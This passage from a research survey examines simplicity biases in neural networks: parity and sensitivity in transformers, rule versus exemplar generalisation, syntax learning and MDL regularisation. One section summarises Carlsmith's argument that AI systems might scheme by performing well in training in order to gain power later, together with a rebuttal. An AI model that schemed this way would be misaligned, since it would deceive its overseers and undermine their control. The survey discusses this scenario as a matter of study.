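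Parity needs 12 mentions as an "or of ands" because no alternative can leave out a feature, so each of the four members needs its own alternative with three tests. If "and" and "or" may nest freely, parity takes 10 mentions and majority 5, as in the table of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's types. Majority is therefore simpler than parity unless the language includes "exclusive or", which makes parity the simpler rule. If each mention halved a rule's prior, majority would be 64 times as probable as parity when both are written as an "or of ands", and parity would be up to four times as probable as majority when "exclusive or" is allowed.

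Both languages can express all 256 concepts, so only evidence from learners can favour one over the other. People find parity the hardest of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's six types and majority much easier, which matches their order of complexity in the first language.

### Small networks and 358 logical languages

Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, tested which languages predict the order of difficulty for networks. They trained 25 networks on each of the 65,536 concepts over four features, about 1.6 million networks in all. Each network had two layers of 16 ReLU units and trained for 400 passes through the data. They measured learning effort as the training error averaged over the whole run, which is low if a network learns a concept quickly.

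They built each language from a subset of nine operators: "not", "and", "or", "not both", "neither", "if … then", its negation, "if and only if", and "exclusive or". Some subsets cannot express every concept, and others give every concept the same shortest length as another subset. They excluded both kinds, which left 358 languages, and found each concept's shortest formula in each language.

The choice of operators can change how simple a concept is, even one as basic as "p and q". In a language with only "not", "or" and "exclusive or", it is written as "not (not p or not q)", one of the longest formulas that any two-feature concept needs in that language. Adding "and" to the language makes its formula one of the shortest.

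Carcassi and Szymanik then compared the concepts' ranking by formula length with their ranking by learning effort. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.77 across the languages and was much lower for those with a parity operator ("exclusive or" or "if and only if"). Such operators allow short formulas for concepts that no single unit can compute by adding up weighted features, and earlier work had shown that these concepts are hard for networks to learn.

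Languages with more operators also tended to correlate better, but this may have little to do with networks. More operators shorten the longest formulas, so more concepts tie in length, and Carcassi and Szymanik suspect that these ties raise the correlation.

Even a correlation of 0.77 does not show how well formula length orders the concepts people are likely to use. Only 70 of the 65,536 concepts depend on two features or fewer, while more than half have seven, eight or nine members out of sixteen. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the order among complicated concepts that people have no word for. It also concerns only how hard concepts are to learn, not how a network generalises.

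Carcassi and Szymanik treat the restriction to four features as a limitation, because the invariance theorem leads them to expect the choice of language to matter less for complex concepts. But the theorem does not apply to formulas, and the example of parity suggests that adding features could make the languages differ more.

They conclude that if human learning data favoured a language with parity operators, those data would not support their networks as a model of human learning. The language that best predicted people's mistakes in the experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues does contain a parity operator, "if and only if", but its advantage over a language with only "and", "or" and "not" was not statistically reliable. Whether human data favour parity operators therefore remains untested.

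### Parity in transformers and recurrent networks

The networks in that study received all four features at once. Networks for text receive a sequence of tokens, and how easily they learn parity depends on how they process the sequence. Before the transformer, the leading design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates an internal memory. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers and LSTMs on strings of 0s and 1s.

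When every weight was drawn uniformly from −10 to 10, random transformers computed functions of much lower average sensitivity than random LSTMs did. With the starting weights that practitioners use, both had low sensitivity, but that of transformers was still lower. Among ten million random LSTMs, about one in 30,000 computed parity of five features. A uniform draw from all 2³² functions would produce it less than once in two billion attempts, so the network prior of an LSTM gives parity far more probability. None of ten million random transformers computed it, so they produce parity much less often than LSTMs do, but the sample is too small to show whether they produce it more or less often than a uniform draw would.

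The same contrast appeared in training. On parity of all 40 features, with 30,000 training strings, LSTMs generalised easily and transformers failed. Bhattamishra and colleagues then made the label depend on the parity of only four of the 40 features, so the network also had to discover which four. Transformers generalised well on this task, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted the training strings perfectly but did little better than guessing on new ones.

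Average sensitivity orders these tasks correctly for transformers, since it is 40 for the full parity and 4 for the sparse one. For LSTMs the order is reversed, and a description language of machines that read the string once fits them better. Such a machine needs only two states to compute the full parity, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd. For the sparse parity it must also track its position in the string, which takes many more states. Bhattamishra and colleagues accept that each design may suit a different kind of task.

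They do not claim that low sensitivity explains why transformers learn sparse parity, only that the two may be related. Another result supports a general bias towards low sensitivity. When they trained both designs on 1,000 randomly labelled strings until neither made errors, the transformers learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. On film reviews, however, transformers did not end up less sensitive than LSTMs, as measured by how often replacing a word changed the model's verdict. The two designs also performed about equally well on versions of the sparse tasks with strings of varying length.

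### Why sensitive functions sit in sharp minima

A minimum is a setting of the weights where no small change reduces the training error. It is sharp if small changes raise the error steeply. Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that for long inputs a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function only in a sharp minimum.

The reason is that attention computes weighted averages. In a string of n tokens, changing one token typically shifts an average by on the order of 1/n. To compute parity, the transformer must flip its answer in response to this small shift, whichever token changed. It can do so with very large weights, or through layer normalisation, which divides the signals at each position by their spread. When that spread is close to zero, the division greatly magnifies tiny differences.

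Hahn and Rofin showed that at least one of these has to grow. Write C for a quantity that increases with the size of the weights, B for the average squared magnification from layer normalisation, and as(f) for the average sensitivity of f. Leaving out a term that vanishes for long inputs, they found

C × B ≥ as(f) / √(n log n).

Parity has an average sensitivity of n, so the right-hand side increases without limit as strings get longer. Average sensitivity increases only like √n for majority and stays at 1 for a single feature, so the bound does not require any growth in either case.

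Extreme magnification requires signals that almost cancel out. A small random change to the weights disrupts this cancellation and removes most of the sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for transformers that are wide compared with their depth, even an arbitrarily small random shift in the weights produces a mean squared change in output of at least about as(f)/n once inputs are long enough. With outputs of −1 and 1, this bound is about 1 for parity and close to 0 for a single feature.

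This also explains the random transformers, because weights that compute a sensitive function occupy only a small volume of weight space. If gradient descent tends to end in flat minima, it may also explain why trained transformers generalise to unseen strings with low-sensitivity functions. Hahn and Rofin tested this by training transformers on random functions of ten features, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The learned functions were less sensitive than the targets, especially with fewer training strings. Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, with answers from either the target or the learned function, and the learned functions had flatter minima.

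The theorems apply in the limit of long inputs and describe the minima, not how training reaches them. They also leave open whether shallow transformers can compute parity. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that one layer is not enough, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than √n times a power of log n. Majority reaches that rate, and one layer can compute majority by averaging all the features and comparing the result with one half. They also constructed a four-layer transformer that computes parity without the impractical design choices of earlier constructions, so with four layers the difficulty is in learning suitable weights.

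The difficulty largely disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate results. At each step it only has to combine one new feature with the parity so far. This is an "exclusive or" of two inputs, which has sensitivity 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low with intermediate steps, even for strings of about 300 features. Writing out the steps has much the same effect on parity as adding "exclusive or" to a description language.

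### Refinements since 2024

Average sensitivity can hide how sensitivity varies between inputs. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole distribution, and in particular how many strings have sensitivity 0. It proves that for long enough strings, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity strings, because functions with too few sensitivity-0 strings occupy zero volume in parameter space.

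Parity is among these functions, but so is "feature 1 is 1", because every string has a sensitivity of exactly 1 under that rule. This is surprising because a single feature has the shortest rule in any of the languages above and a lower average sensitivity than majority does. Majority has a huge number of sensitivity-0 strings, and transformers learned it reliably in their experiments. Yet Bhattamishra and colleagues had trained transformers successfully on single-feature rules with up to 700 features. The theorem does not show that single features are hard at the lengths they tested, because it concerns one set of weights that must work, with a fixed margin of confidence, for strings of every length, while they trained a separate network for each length.

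Another refinement writes a function as a weighted sum of parities over sets of features. This is always possible when "yes" and "no" are coded as 1 and −1, as are the feature values. Majority of three is half the sum of the three single features, minus half the parity of all three. Average sensitivity is the mean size of the sets, weighted by the squared coefficients. For majority, each squared coefficient is 1/4, so the average sensitivity is again (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5. The function's degree is the size of the largest set in the sum, here 3.

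Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derived an upper bound on a transformer's error on new inputs. The bound rises with both the degree and the number of parities in the sum. In their experiments with 8,192 training examples, the gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with the degree, and more steeply for functions with more parities. The number of parities is a description length in a language with only parities and weighted addition. By that measure alone, a single parity would be as simple as a function can be, however many features it covers, so the degree has to account for its difficulty.

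The derivation assumes that the learner finds a solution no sharper than a hand-built one, with weights no larger overall. The trained networks satisfied this assumption, with sharpness and overall weight size both roughly a hundred times smaller than in the hand-built solution. However, the experiments used real-valued outputs, and the highest degree for which training succeeded was 5.

A bias towards low sensitivity can also lead a transformer to the wrong function. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) labelled strings correctly, then flipped features at random before training. Suppose the true rule is "all five features are 1" and each feature flips with probability 0.2. A string that reads 11111 after the flips was 11111 before them only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the most accurate rule for the noisy strings is to always answer "no", which is less sensitive than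 the true rule. Transformers typically failed to recover random functions of a few features from such data, although their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible. They did recover sparse parities and majorities of an odd number of features, for which the true rule is also the best predictor on noisy strings. LSTMs have a weaker bias towards low sensitivity but failed too, so Peters and colleagues do not attribute the failure to simplicity bias alone.

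These biases depend on the network's design. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), Teney, Jiang and colleagues kept the transformer's overall structure but replaced its fixed non-linear functions with ones they optimised for a single task, such as addition. The modified transformers learned some tasks two to three times faster, but many did worse than the standard design on other tasks. The choice of functions affects which solutions a transformer learns easily, much as the choice of operators affects which formulas are short.

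### Telling the measures apart

On small concepts, formula length and sensitivity are hard to separate. For Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's six types, the shortest "and/or/not" formulas have 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10 feature mentions, and the average sensitivities are 1, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 3. The two correlate at 0.94. Any learner that finds type I easy and type VI hard will fit both measures well, whether or not it represents formulas.

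Neither sensitivity nor formula length alone reproduces the full human order of difficulty on this set, and they differ in how they rank the middle types. Sensitivity makes type II harder than types III and IV, as it is for rhesus monkeys but not usually for people. Because sensitivity counts changes to every feature alike, it is a better guide to learners that cannot ignore an irrelevant feature. Formula length comes closer to the usual human order, since it ties type II with type III and makes it simpler than types IV and V. A parity operator would shorten type II's formula to two feature mentions and so put it ahead of type III, but it would also make type VI simpler than type IV.

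Larger concepts are better tests of these measures. Written as an "or of ands", majority of five features takes 30 feature mentions and parity of four takes 32, so formula length predicts that they are almost equally hard to learn. Average sensitivity is 1.9 for the majority and 4 for the parity. Peters and colleagues trained networks on both, hiding the relevant features among 20, and found the parity much harder to learn. Degree wrongly predicts that the majority is harder, since it is 5 for the majority and 4 for the parity. With eleven features, majority takes 2,772 mentions, but its average sensitivity is only 2.7 and a single unit with equal weights can compute it.

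For transformers on long strings, average sensitivity predicts difficulty better than formula length in these logical languages does. For small networks on four features, formula length in a language without parity operators predicts difficulty fairly well, but Carcassi and Szymanik did not test whether sensitivity predicts it as well or better. Sensitivity is a serious alternative predictor, because Bhattamishra and colleagues found that it correlated substantially with the size of the smallest "or of ands" formula for the functions of random networks with seven features.

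None of these measures can identify which rule a network will adopt when several fit. For the nine labelled drawings, D1 ("feature 1 is 0") has an average sensitivity of 1 and the exact rule D2 has 1.5, so D1 is simpler by sensitivity, as it is by formula length. But "feature 3 is 0" ties with D1 on both measures, as it did in the toy code.

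## Which rule networks adopt when the training data fit several

Researchers determine which rule a network adopts by training it on examples that two rules fit equally well, then testing it on inputs where the rules give different answers.

### The missing green circle

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, used a design with two features. Green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", and each object is also a diamond or a circle. The learner never sees a green circle in training, and has to name one in the test. What it has seen varies between three conditions:

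| Condition | Training examples | Rule learner's answer | Exemplar learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Either |

Partial exposure separates the two kinds of learner. Shape alone cannot explain the labels, because the two diamonds are labelled differently. "Green" and "green and diamond-shaped" both fit, but "green" uses only one feature, so a grammar prior favours it and labels the green circle "dax". An exemplar learner favours neither label, because the green circle shares one feature with the green diamond and one with the purple circle.

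Dasgupta and colleagues derived two measures from this design. Feature-level bias is accuracy in the cue-conflict condition minus 0.5, and shows which feature the learner relies on when both predict the label. Exemplar bias is accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy in the partial-exposure condition, and is zero for a pure rule learner.

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried their measures on points in a plane, where neither feature was easier to learn than the other. A linear classifier had no exemplar bias, while a Gaussian process, which generalises by similarity, had a high one. Small ReLU networks fell in between, and larger networks had more exemplar bias than smaller ones. From these tests and others on text and images, they concluded that standard networks favour some features over others and generalise mainly by similarity.

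Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) got a different result when they ran the same test on small transformers, in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. Each artificial object was a list of 64 numbers, with each half representing one feature. When the partial-exposure examples were training data, the transformers always followed the one-feature rule. When the examples appeared only in the input, after training on other tasks that both strategies could solve, the transformers split their answers evenly between the two labels, as an exemplar learner would.

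Chan and colleagues reversed the second result by first training the transformer on sequences that required a one-feature rule. They also found that a language model with 70 billion parameters gave rule-based answers when it was shown examples in its prompt, while one with a billion parameters gave hardly any. The rule "green" is equally long in all these cases, so its length cannot explain the differences.

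The frequency of the examples doesn't explain the result either. Chan and colleagues usually showed one combination twice as often as the others so that the two labels were equally frequent, but the pattern was the same without the repetition. Dasgupta and colleagues found that training sets with the same overall correlation between the irrelevant feature and the label led to different generalisations, depending on which combinations of features they contained.

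### When a network uses only the easiest feature

In the partial-exposure test, only one feature predicts every label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied cases where many features do. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed for a boundary that separates the labels as well as that feature allows. A "linear" feature needs one cut, with all the positive examples on one side. A "5-slab" feature needs four cuts because its positive and negative examples lie in five alternating bands.

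Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one linear feature and many 5-slab features. Each feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled the values of one or more features among the test examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, but shuffling all the others at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. When the linear feature was removed, the networks learned the 5-slab features with perfect accuracy.

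The result was the same for images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. Every image in one class had a zero and a car, and every image in the other had a one and a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

These experiments do not support formula length over other measures of simplicity. In a description language with thresholds as primitives, a rule with one threshold is shorter than a rule with four, so formula length and the number of cuts agree. But Shah and colleagues also rotated the artificial data at random before training, so each input was a mixture of all the features, and the linear feature became a weighted sum of all the inputs. A language restricted to thresholds on single inputs has no short rule for such a sum, but the networks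 still used the linear feature. In Kruschke's 1993 experiment, people found a rotated boundary much harder to learn, so a language that suits people may be a poor choice for these networks.

Another experiment is hard to reconcile with any simplicity prior. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy, so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, while the other features, now 7-slabs, still predicted all of them. The networks still used only the linear feature. They classified 98% to 99.9% of the training examples correctly but only about 95% of new ones, which suggests that they memorised most of the exceptions to the linear rule individually.

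With enough examples, minimum description length should favour the 7-slab rule, because encoding the exceptions to the linear rule takes more and more bits. The networks had enough examples to learn the 7-slab features perfectly when the linear feature was absent, and tuning the training settings did not change the outcome.

The order of learning may explain this better. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites several studies in which networks learned simple functions before complex ones. Once the linear feature accounts for nearly all the labels, little error remains to push the weights towards anything else. A network could then keep its first adequate rule, even if a better one would have a shorter total description.

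The length of a rule may also matter less than how easily a network can extract the relevant features from its inputs. Shah and colleagues cite work by Hermann and Lampinen in which training made networks rely more on useful features that could already be partly read from an untrained network's activations. For example, "the animal is brown" and "the animal is a bear" are equally short if both properties are primitives, but detecting brown in an image takes much less computation than recognising a bear.

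*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* found that a bias towards simplicity can harm performance on some groups in the data even when all groups are equally common, because some are more complex for the model than others. The artificial data limit how far such findings extend. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies relied on partly artificial datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

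### Word order or sentence structure

Forming questions in English provides a test in which the two rules differ in kind. "My walrus does move" becomes a question when the auxiliary verb "does" moves to the front. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule wrongly puts "doesn't" first.

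In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained recurrent networks on questions that fit both rules, then tested the networks on questions that fit only one. They trained each design 100 times, with different random initial weights. The table shows the median proportion of test questions that began with the main clause's auxiliary, as the hierarchical rule requires. The GRU is similar to the LSTM but has a simpler memory. Attention in these networks gives access to earlier words, which the network selects either by position alone or partly by content.

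| Network | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Failed to learn the task | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The rules and the training data are the same in every cell, so the large differences must come from the networks and their training. Attention by content made the simple network more hierarchical than attention by position did, but it made the GRU less hierarchical. Part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs comes from a function that keeps the GRU's internal signals between −1 and 1. When McCoy and colleagues added a similar limit to the LSTM with attention by position, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.43. They suggest that unbounded signals make it easier for a network to count words, and so to follow linear order.

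Simple networks with content-based attention also scored anywhere from 0.17 to 0.90, depending only on their initial weights and the order of the examples. This variation is compatible with a simplicity prior, because a learner that draws one rule from a posterior also varies from run to run. But the prior would then have to predict how often each rule occurs. Comparing the lengths of two rules is not enough for that without a scale that converts length into probability.

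A second task tested whether the high-scoring networks generally preferred hierarchical rules. The task was to put past-tense sentences into the present, where "my zebra by the yaks swam" becomes "my zebra by the yaks swims" if the verb agrees with its subject, but "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. Every network that read words in sequence and learned the task overwhelmingly made the verb agree with the nearest noun. Only a network that processed each sentence along its correct grammatical tree was consistently hierarchical, scoring 0.99 on questions and 0.94 on tense. It could still learn the linear rules when the training data required them, so the tree structure gave it a preference for hierarchical rules but did not prevent it from learning linear ones.

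### Predicting every word

Shikhar Murty and others found in 2023 that transformers without built-in trees can generalise hierarchically if training continues long after they fit the training data. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) traced the difference from earlier work to the training objective. Most of the earlier experiments scored the network only on the question it formed from a sentence, whereas a language-modelling objective also scores its prediction of every word in the original sentence.

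Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, with five random starts each. Only language modelling led to strong hierarchical generalisation on all the tasks. It averaged about 75% on English questions and on tense, but some runs reached 100% on every task. GRUs also generalised hierarchically on questions under this objective, but not when scored on the output alone. Language modelling doesn't change the length of either rule for forming questions, but it requires the network to explain more of the data, and a hierarchical description may be simpler for whole sentences.

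Transformers scored only on their output during training also did well on the tense task, but they could have done so without the hierarchical rule, because a third rule, "agree with the first noun", gives the correct main verb in every test sentence. Ahuja and colleagues tried to recover word categories, such as "singular noun", from the networks' internal signals. Their accuracy was 99% for a network trained by language modelling, but only 50% for one scored on its output. The second network had probably not learned the hierarchical rule.

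### Whether the simpler grammar predicts the outcome

Ahuja and colleagues tested the idea that hierarchy simplifies the whole sentence by calculating Bayesian posteriors for rival grammars and comparing them with what transformers learned. They used an agreement task with only present-tense sentences. Each hypothesis is a complete grammar that generates sentences, whereas in Rational Rules a single grammar generates all the candidate rules.

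The prior penalises grammars for their size. Suppose a grammar G has n placeholders, and placeholder k has mₖ productions with probabilities θₖ and right-hand sides rₖ₁, rₖ₂ and so on. Then

P(G) = P(n) × ∏ₖ [P(mₖ) × P(θₖ) × ∏ᵢ P(rₖᵢ)].

In the main calculation, each additional placeholder halves P(n) and each additional production halves P(mₖ). Each symbol in a production also lowers the grammar's prior probability. The grammar's likelihood is the probability that it generates the training data.

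Ahuja and colleagues compared four grammars. A context-free grammar makes each verb agree with its subject. A regular grammar, which builds sentences word by word from left to right, makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. A "flat" grammar lists the training sentences and generates nothing else, and a "one-state" grammar lets any kind of word follow any other. The training data contained either 120 or 12 types of sentence, where a type is a sequence of word categories such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The values below are natural logarithms, and the grammar with the highest (least negative) posterior is preferred.

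| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Posterior, 120 types | Prior, 12 types | Likelihood, 12 types | Posterior, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free (hierarchical) | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Regular (linear) | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Flat | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

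With 120 types, the context-free grammar scores better overall because it is smaller. It can define a noun phrase once and use it anywhere in a sentence, so it needs 38 productions where the regular grammar needs 63. The regular grammar fits the data slightly better, but not enough to offset its larger size. Transformers trained on these data chose the hierarchically correct main verb in nearly 100% of the test sentences.

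With 12 types, the one-state grammar had the highest posterior, and transformers scored around 50%, showing no preference for either agreement rule. Ahuja and colleagues count this as a second success because the best grammar was neither the hierarchical nor the linear one. The order of the posteriors stayed the same when they varied the strength of the penalties.

The second success is less convincing than the first. When only the two rules are compared, the context-free grammar is still ahead by 17 units, or odds of about 24 million to 1, yet the transformers did not favour it. The one-state grammar predicts indifference between the rules only because it has no agreement at all, so it would also get the agreement wrong in sentences like those in the training data.

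Ahuja and colleagues explained the transformers' behaviour better by searching for more compact grammars, merging placeholders wherever this raised the posterior. For the 12 types, the best result was a context-free grammar with a posterior of −155 that also generated sentences following the linear rule, which is closer to what the transformers did. For the 120 types, the hierarchical grammar still had the higher posterior, but merging reduced its lead over the regular grammar from 229 units to 67, so much of the original lead came from redundancy in the hand-written regular grammar.

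The calculation also counts each sentence type only once. The flat grammar gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, and its total of −574 equals 120 × ln(1/120), with one term per type. The transformers trained on 50,000 sentences, so they saw each type about 417 times even in a single pass. As with the nine drawings, repetition weakens the prior. If every type counted about 11 times, the regular grammar would score as well as the context-free one, and at about 94 times the flat grammar would score better than both. A learner that treated all 50,000 sentences as separate evidence would therefore memorise the list of types.

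Ahuja and colleagues took the practice of counting types from work by Amy Perfors and others on how children learn syntax, which aimed to study abstract structure apart from word frequency. The choice is reasonable, but the successful prediction depends on it, and nothing in the training procedure makes the network count this way.

Network depth also mattered. On the 12-type data, transformers with two layers almost always followed the linear rule, while those with more than four layers showed no preference. The posteriors do not depend on depth, so they cannot explain this difference. Ahuja and colleagues claim only that the better grammar correlates with the network's behaviour, not that the network contains the grammar. With just two main training sets, there is little evidence even for the correlation.

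### Several rules in one network

A network may also contain a second rule that its answers don't reveal. Each layer of a transformer has several attention mechanisms, called heads, that work in parallel. Ahuja and colleagues searched for heads that they could switch off to leave a smaller network with a particular behaviour. After 15,000 training steps on questions, the full network followed the hierarchical rule 30% of the time. One subset of its heads followed that rule and another followed the linear rule, each 100% of the time.

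The linear subnetwork appeared after about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000. Both remained for most of the rest of training, even as the full network became more hierarchical. The same search found neither subnetwork in networks with random weights. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, no linear subnetwork formed. Ambiguous data therefore seem to have led the network to develop both rules and keep them for much of training, rather than adopt just one.

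Longer training can move networks towards either simpler or more complex solutions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences from a fixed number of random processes, in which the next symbol depends on the current one. It compared their predictions with those of Bayesian learners that either recognised one of the training processes or estimated a new process from the sequence itself. With an intermediate number of training processes, the transformers first learned to handle new processes, then lost this ability as they fitted the training processes more closely. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, longer training led networks to favour the more general rule. A fixed prior over rules does not predict either change without an account of how training moves networks between solutions.

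### One bias for many tasks

Teney and colleagues tested whether one set of inductive biases could suit many tasks. They optimised the non-linear functions in transformers for each task, then swapped these functions between tasks. To keep the functions from suiting only one set of weights, they trained several networks in parallel with shared functions, and adjusted the functions on data that wasn't used to train the weights. After optimising the functions, they fixed them and trained new networks from scratch.

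On eight small algorithmic tasks, the few benefits that carried over did so mostly between similar tasks, such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed. On English text and computer code, the improvements were small, but designs optimised for one dataset worked about equally well on the others. Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard transformer suits language well, code somewhat less well, and algorithmic tasks poorly.

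The optimised designs also made results on some tasks less dependent on the random initialisation. This fits the view that chance matters most when a network's biases do not favour the right solution. The experiments were tiny by the standards of current language models. Teney and colleagues changed only the activation functions, and left open whether optimising one design for several tasks would avoid the trade-off.

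### Forecasting goals from simplicity

Some writers have used simplicity to predict what goals a trained AI system would have. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers systems that perform well in training as a way to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to do this, so many goals are compatible with good performance. One argument is that training is likely to produce such a system because so many goals would lead to one. Another is that training favours simplicity, and the simplest of these goals is probably simpler than the one the developers intended. Carlsmith takes both arguments seriously, but he thinks the advantage in simplicity is probably small.

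Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same counting would wrongly predict that networks never generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. They also rejected the assumption that a network has a separate place for a goal, which training could fill with any of the candidate goals.

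Only the Boolean networks, and not the unbiased learner, did better than chance, which supports the objection to arguments that merely count possible goals. The number of goals still matters under a prior, though. An argument that weighted each goal by its probability under the network's actual bias would avoid the objection, but nobody has measured that bias for goals.

The ambiguous-data experiments support one premise of the worry, that good performance in training does not determine what a network does elsewhere. They give much less support to forecasts based on which goal is simplest. Ahuja and colleagues had to write out the rival grammars and decide how to count the data just to predict whether a verb would agree with its subject or the nearest noun, and their prediction still missed the effect of depth. There is no agreed language in which to describe goals and compare the lengths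 of their descriptions. The networks in these experiments also had no plans about their own training, so whether they relied on colour or shape, or on one rule of grammar or another, cannot show how likely scheming is.

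## Extrapolation to longer inputs and training for short descriptions

Two rules that fit the same training data can also disagree on longer inputs. A rule written as a program applies to inputs of any length, because a loop can run as often as necessary. A trained network also gives an answer for longer inputs, but it may have fitted only the lengths in its training data. Researchers call accuracy on longer inputs "length generalisation".

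### Counting a's and b's

The language aⁿbⁿ consists of strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. A short program can recognise it by adding 1 to a counter for each a, subtracting 1 for each b, and checking that the count ends at zero and that no a follows a b. A recurrent network can keep this count in a single unit, with weights of 1 and −1, so it handles a thousand a's the same way as three.

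In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict each next symbol in strings from this and five other languages. In their aⁿbⁿ strings, another a follows each a with probability 0.7, and otherwise the b's begin. After the first b, the rest of the string is certain, because the number of b's must match the number of a's. A network that gets all these probabilities right needs an average of 2.94 bits to encode a string, the minimum possible over the whole language. The exact network they used, which they call "golden", takes 139 bits to describe.

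Other rules fit a finite sample just as well. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner that knows the label of every string of up to four symbols, with 0 and 1 in place of a and b. Only 01 and 0011 belong, and "accept 01 and 0011" may well be shorter than a rule that counts. Longer training strings add entries to the list but leave the counting rule unchanged, so counting becomes the shorter rule only once the strings are long enough.

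Predicting from simplicity that a network will extrapolate therefore requires three claims to be true: that the network can compute a short solution that works at every length, that the training objective scores this solution better than other solutions on the available data, and that the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, finds it. Each claim can be false even when the ones before it are true.

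### When the simplest fitting rule extrapolates

In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) ignore the optimiser and study a learner with unlimited computing time. It sees the labels of all strings up to some length and returns the simplest rule that fits them. A 1967 result by E. Mark Gold implies that such a learner eventually finds the right rule, for any class of rules that a program can list. Chen and colleagues asked how long the training strings must be for the learner to find it.

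A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string once and has a fixed number of states. If the target is an automaton with c states, a learner that picks the automaton with the fewest states that fits its training data can learn the target exactly from the labels of all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols. The target fits these labels, so the automaton the learner picks has at most c states. Two automata with at most c states that compute different functions always disagree on some string of at most 2c − 2 symbols. The learner's automaton matches the target on all of these strings, so it matches on longer strings too. Parity takes two states, so the learner can infer it from the seven binary strings with at most two symbols.

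No finite automaton recognises aⁿbⁿ, because it would need a separate state for every possible count. A context-free grammar can generate the language, but Chen and colleagues prove that no computable formula can take the size of a target context-free grammar and give a length of training strings that suffices for learning it. Such a formula would make it possible to decide whether any two context-free grammars generate the same language, which no algorithm can do in general. The test would compare the two grammars on all strings up to the length given for the larger one. If they agreed, the learner would receive the same data from both and return the same answer, so the languages would be identical. A particular language such as aⁿbⁿ may still be easy to learn, since the proof rules out only a general guarantee.

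### Counting the bits in a network

To train a network for a short description, one needs a way to measure its length. Abudy and colleagues encode the number of units, the type, activation function and bias of each unit, and the connections between them. They write each weight as a fraction, with a sign, a numerator and a denominator. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, whose two numbers take five binary digits between them. The smaller weight 0.02234 is 1117/50,000, which takes 27. (The code adds further digits to mark where each number ends.)

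The usual penalties on weights rank 0.1 and 0.02234 the other way round. L1 regularisation adds the absolute values of the weights to the training error, and L2 adds their squares, each multiplied by a coefficient λ. The L2 penalty for 0.1 is about 20 times the penalty for 0.02234. A network could therefore store details of its training data in the digits of small weights with almost no increase in an L1 or L2 penalty, whereas an MDL penalty would increase more because those digits lengthen the description.

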